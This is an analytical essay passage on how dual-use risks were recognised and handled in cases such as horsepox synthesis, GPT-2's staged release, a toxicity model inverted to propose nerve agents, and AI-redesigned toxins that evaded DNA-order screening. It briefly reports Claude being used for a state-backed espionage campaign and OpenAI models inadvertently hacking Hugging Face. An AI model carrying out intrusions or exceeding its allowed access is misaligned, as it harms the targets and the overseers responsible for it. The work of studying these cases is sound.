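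Berger (2024) reports that Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization committee in 2016 that they had already made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) call their own horsepox work dual-use research of concern, because any method that can assemble horsepox could also be used for smallpox. They had obtained their institution's approvals and a legal review, and had asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They hoped horsepox might serve as a safer smallpox vaccine and the method would help engineer viruses against cancer.

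Other journals rejected the paper, at least partly over biosecurity. *PLOS ONE* sent it to a committee of editors and outside experts, who agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018. When several journals can each publish a paper, the most permissive one decides whether it appears, just as the most optimistic lab decides whether research goes ahead in the unilateralist's curse.

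The argument afterwards was mostly about how much the work added to existing risk. David Evans, who led the research, said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that everything the paper described was already well known in the field. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) replied that the team had overcome several obstacles for the first time, and that the United States was already stockpiling a safer vaccine. It also criticised the journal's committee for giving no evidence that the vaccine benefits were large enough. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit some kinds of attackers.

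Noyce and Evans argued in their defence that talented scientists don't need a blueprint and that everyone else lacks the skills and equipment. Both arguments are plausible, but they leave out people who need a blueprint and are able to use one, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Nobody in the dispute estimated how many such people there were.

A better checklist would have made little difference. The Dutch Quickscan includes a question about extinct agents, which an honest researcher would have had to answer "yes", but the Canadian team already knew that. People disagreed over how to weigh the risk, which readers of a checklist still have to decide for themselves.

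### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text fluently for several paragraphs. The company initially published only the smallest of four versions because it thought people might use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

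OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and to let outside researchers test the models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so the last step of the release added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. Meanwhile, two graduate students at Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI was becoming less able to delay anyone by withholding its version.

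OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. It found people discussing misuse on public forums, but they seemed to lack the skills to carry it out, and their interest had faded by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed these discussions to press coverage of the model's announcement. If so, the warning attracted some would-be misusers, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

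Within weeks of the full release, a student, Max Weiss, had shown that one of the predicted harms was feasible. His paper *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes using GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to a US government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. These made up more than half of the comments the government received. Weiss then told officials and withdrew his comments.

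Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the model's danger to get attention. The lack of observed misuse could mean that they were right, that the release was slow enough to prevent misuse, or that misuse went unnoticed. Forum posts are little help in learning about skilled groups, which don't discuss their plans in public. The delay had few downsides, and it gave researchers time to build software for detecting the model's text.

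### A drug-discovery model, 2022

A small company in North Carolina used AI to design possible medicines, and its software predicted which molecules would be toxic so that chemists could avoid them. Nobody on the team had thought about misuse until a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to give a talk on how someone could misuse such technology.

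*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers preparing for a talk had their model look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The team made none of them, so the predictions remain untested, and producing a chemical weapon takes materials and skills that the software doesn't provide. The researchers had worked on toxicity for years and called themselves naive for not having considered the danger. Their published account does not list the new molecules.

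A single question was enough to reveal the risk, and a form could have included that question years earlier. The Stanford team that worked on toxic chemicals recognised almost the same danger while filling in its statement for the Ethics and Society Review. Two anecdotes can't establish how often such prompts work, but they suggest that specialists can miss an obvious misuse because they have always worked towards the opposite goal, and that a simple prompt can be enough to make them consider it.

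### Protein design and DNA orders, 2023 to 2025

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin to evade the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of altered designs on a computer and asked DNA companies to screen them, and nearly all of the designs passed.

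This was a red-team test of other organisations' safeguards, and the team had to decide whom to tell before a fix existed. At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team followed the software security practice of keeping a flaw secret until users have a fix. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team considered people close enough to the problem to be told if they had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours.

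Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the partners worked confidentially for ten months on tests and repairs, and that companies around the world adopted the new software. The software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous designs but still missed a few. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the designs in either group would have been toxic.

The researchers then consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts on what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could build on the work, while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. The journal accepted a later version, Wittmann and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), with access to the sensitive data and code restricted. A nonprofit, IBBIS, holds this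 material in tiers according to how hazardous it is. Scientists who want access state their identity, affiliation and purpose, a committee of experts reviews the request, and those it approves sign an agreement. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running, which includes provisions for releasing the material when the risk has passed.

The bird flu board had called for a channel of this kind in 2012 but had none to use. The protein team could build one because it had money, contacts and a cooperative journal. A fairly small number of companies could also fix its problem, whereas the voice lab would have no such fix to send out.

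### Two decisions about cryptography, 2026

Anthropic has published one set of attacks on cryptography in full and withheld another. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners before releasing the full method with working code.

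No product used HAWK, so publication gave criminals nothing to attack. Publication also let outsiders check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that such attacks are extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green added that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, since the internet is now choosing its new standards. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

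Anthropic ended its July report by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate effects in the real world. It soon faced a similar decision. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people use today. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

| | HAWK, July | Unnamed algorithms, December |
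|---|---|---|
| In use? | No | Yes |
| Who knew before the public | The designers, the US government and industry partners | The US government |
| What the developers published | The full method and working code | That weaknesses exist, and which new standards are unaffected |
| Who can check the finding | Anyone | Only people with access |
| Remedy | Abandon the scheme or double its keys | Move to post-quantum standards |

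Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and declined to say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These precautions are meant to prevent someone from stealing the write-up or getting a model to rediscover the findings.

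Withholding the details caused confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week of rumours that common forms of encryption were broken and that banks might be days or weeks from exposure. Even the specialist press had trouble working out what had happened. When the US National Security Agency urged a faster switch to new standards on 2 December, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the advice to papers that Anthropic had published that week on the mathematics behind two of those standards. Three days later, the companies explained that the withheld weaknesses were unrelated to those papers. They could have prevented some of the confusion, without helping an attacker, by saying earlier what was not affected.

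The decision to withhold the methods still seems right. US federal agencies have until 2030 to finish switching to the new standards, so publishing the methods could have left many systems exposed for years. By contrast, Anthropic openly published the papers on the new standards, although governments were already telling people to adopt those standards. It judged that the results did not amount to a practical break. Together, the three decisions suggest a rule that depends on both whether people use a system and whether an attack on it would work in practice.

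### Who noticed, and what prompted them

| Case | Who brought misuse into the review | Stage | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | Journal editors | Finished manuscripts | The editors' own judgement |
| Horsepox | The researchers, then outside critics | During the research and after it | Approvals and consultations |
| GPT-2 | The developer | Finished model, before release | The developer's list of likely misuses |
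| Drug discovery | Organisers of a conference | Software already in use | An invitation to speak |
| Protein design | A researcher at Microsoft | Design tools already public | A question, then a red-team test |
| Cryptography | The developers | Before release of the models | Tests of what the models could do |

No self-assessment checklist caught the risk in any of these cases. In the protein and cryptography cases, researchers went looking for a weakness and kept control of the details until they had decided what to do. In the bird flu case, the reviewers were reacting to a finished paper and had few options left. These cases favour active searching, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because when a checklist works, someone quietly changes a plan and the project never becomes well known as a case of misuse risk.

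### What people predicted and what happened

No publicly known attack has used the altered bird flu viruses, a smallpox virus made by the horsepox method, or a toxin or nerve agent that an AI model designed. The cryptographic findings are too recent to judge.

Past biological attackers mostly chose cruder methods than the ones reviewers worry about. Holtcamp describes a cult that contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella* in 1984 and made 751 people ill. Another cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, tried to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin but failed. Research that contributed to harm could look harmless. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used the findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that damaged people's health in the Vietnam War. Holtcamp points out that a reviewer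 would probably not have flagged the thesis, because it did not discuss military tactics.

Predictions about the kind of AI misuse have been more accurate than predictions about its timing or source. The scams and propaganda that OpenAI expected from GPT-2 mostly appeared years later, with more capable models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI said it had acted against more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. It found that these networks were mostly using AI to speed up old methods rather than gaining new ways to attack.

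In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged fully automated, advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The forecast was right that people would stay involved, but they did much less than its readers would have expected.

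The warnings of 2026 were more urgent. In June, intelligence agencies said AI-enabled attacks were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell the models or the defences, which is a reason to look for other evidence. That evidence included real breaches. In one, in July, OpenAI's own models inadvertently hacked the company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This was not misuse, so a review that considered only malicious outsiders would have missed it.

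Developers' reports of misuse are also incomplete. A company can monitor what people do on its own service, but not what they do with weights they have downloaded. It also chooses which cases to publish, and may prefer those in which it stopped the attacker. The reports are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not of how common they are.

### Why cases mislead

The famous cases are a small and unusual sample. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that the US biosecurity board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The National Academies could not tell whether dangerous research was rare or going unnoticed, because nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors rejected or changed over dual-use concerns.

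Public disputes also make review seem to come later than it does. Suppose researchers plan 100 dangerous projects, and supervisors and funders stop 60 before work begins. Nobody writes about those 60. Of the 40 that go ahead, four end in a public argument over a finished paper. Someone who studies only those four will conclude that review always comes too late, although it came early in 60 of the 100 cases. The real proportions are unknown, but computer scientists have said in interviews that they dropped ideas because of possible harm, and no case study covers those ideas.

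Successful reviews can remain unknown to the public even when they involve many people. The protein-design team worked in confidence for most of two years, and if it had repaired the software and published nothing, outsiders would not know about the work. Near misses become public mainly when an organisation chooses to discuss them, as iGEM did with the cockroach fungus case.

Much of what is known about these cases also comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own decisions, and the horsepox researchers defend theirs. Their facts may be right, but an organisation that handled a risk badly is less likely to write a detailed account of it.

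Journals could reduce these problems by reporting how many papers they changed or turned down over misuse, and funders could do the same for proposals. Even with better records, nobody could know what GPT-2's staged release prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. Similarly, no attack followed the publication of the bird flu details that the board first wanted to withhold, but nobody can tell whether the 12 members who voted to publish them judged the risk correctly or were lucky.
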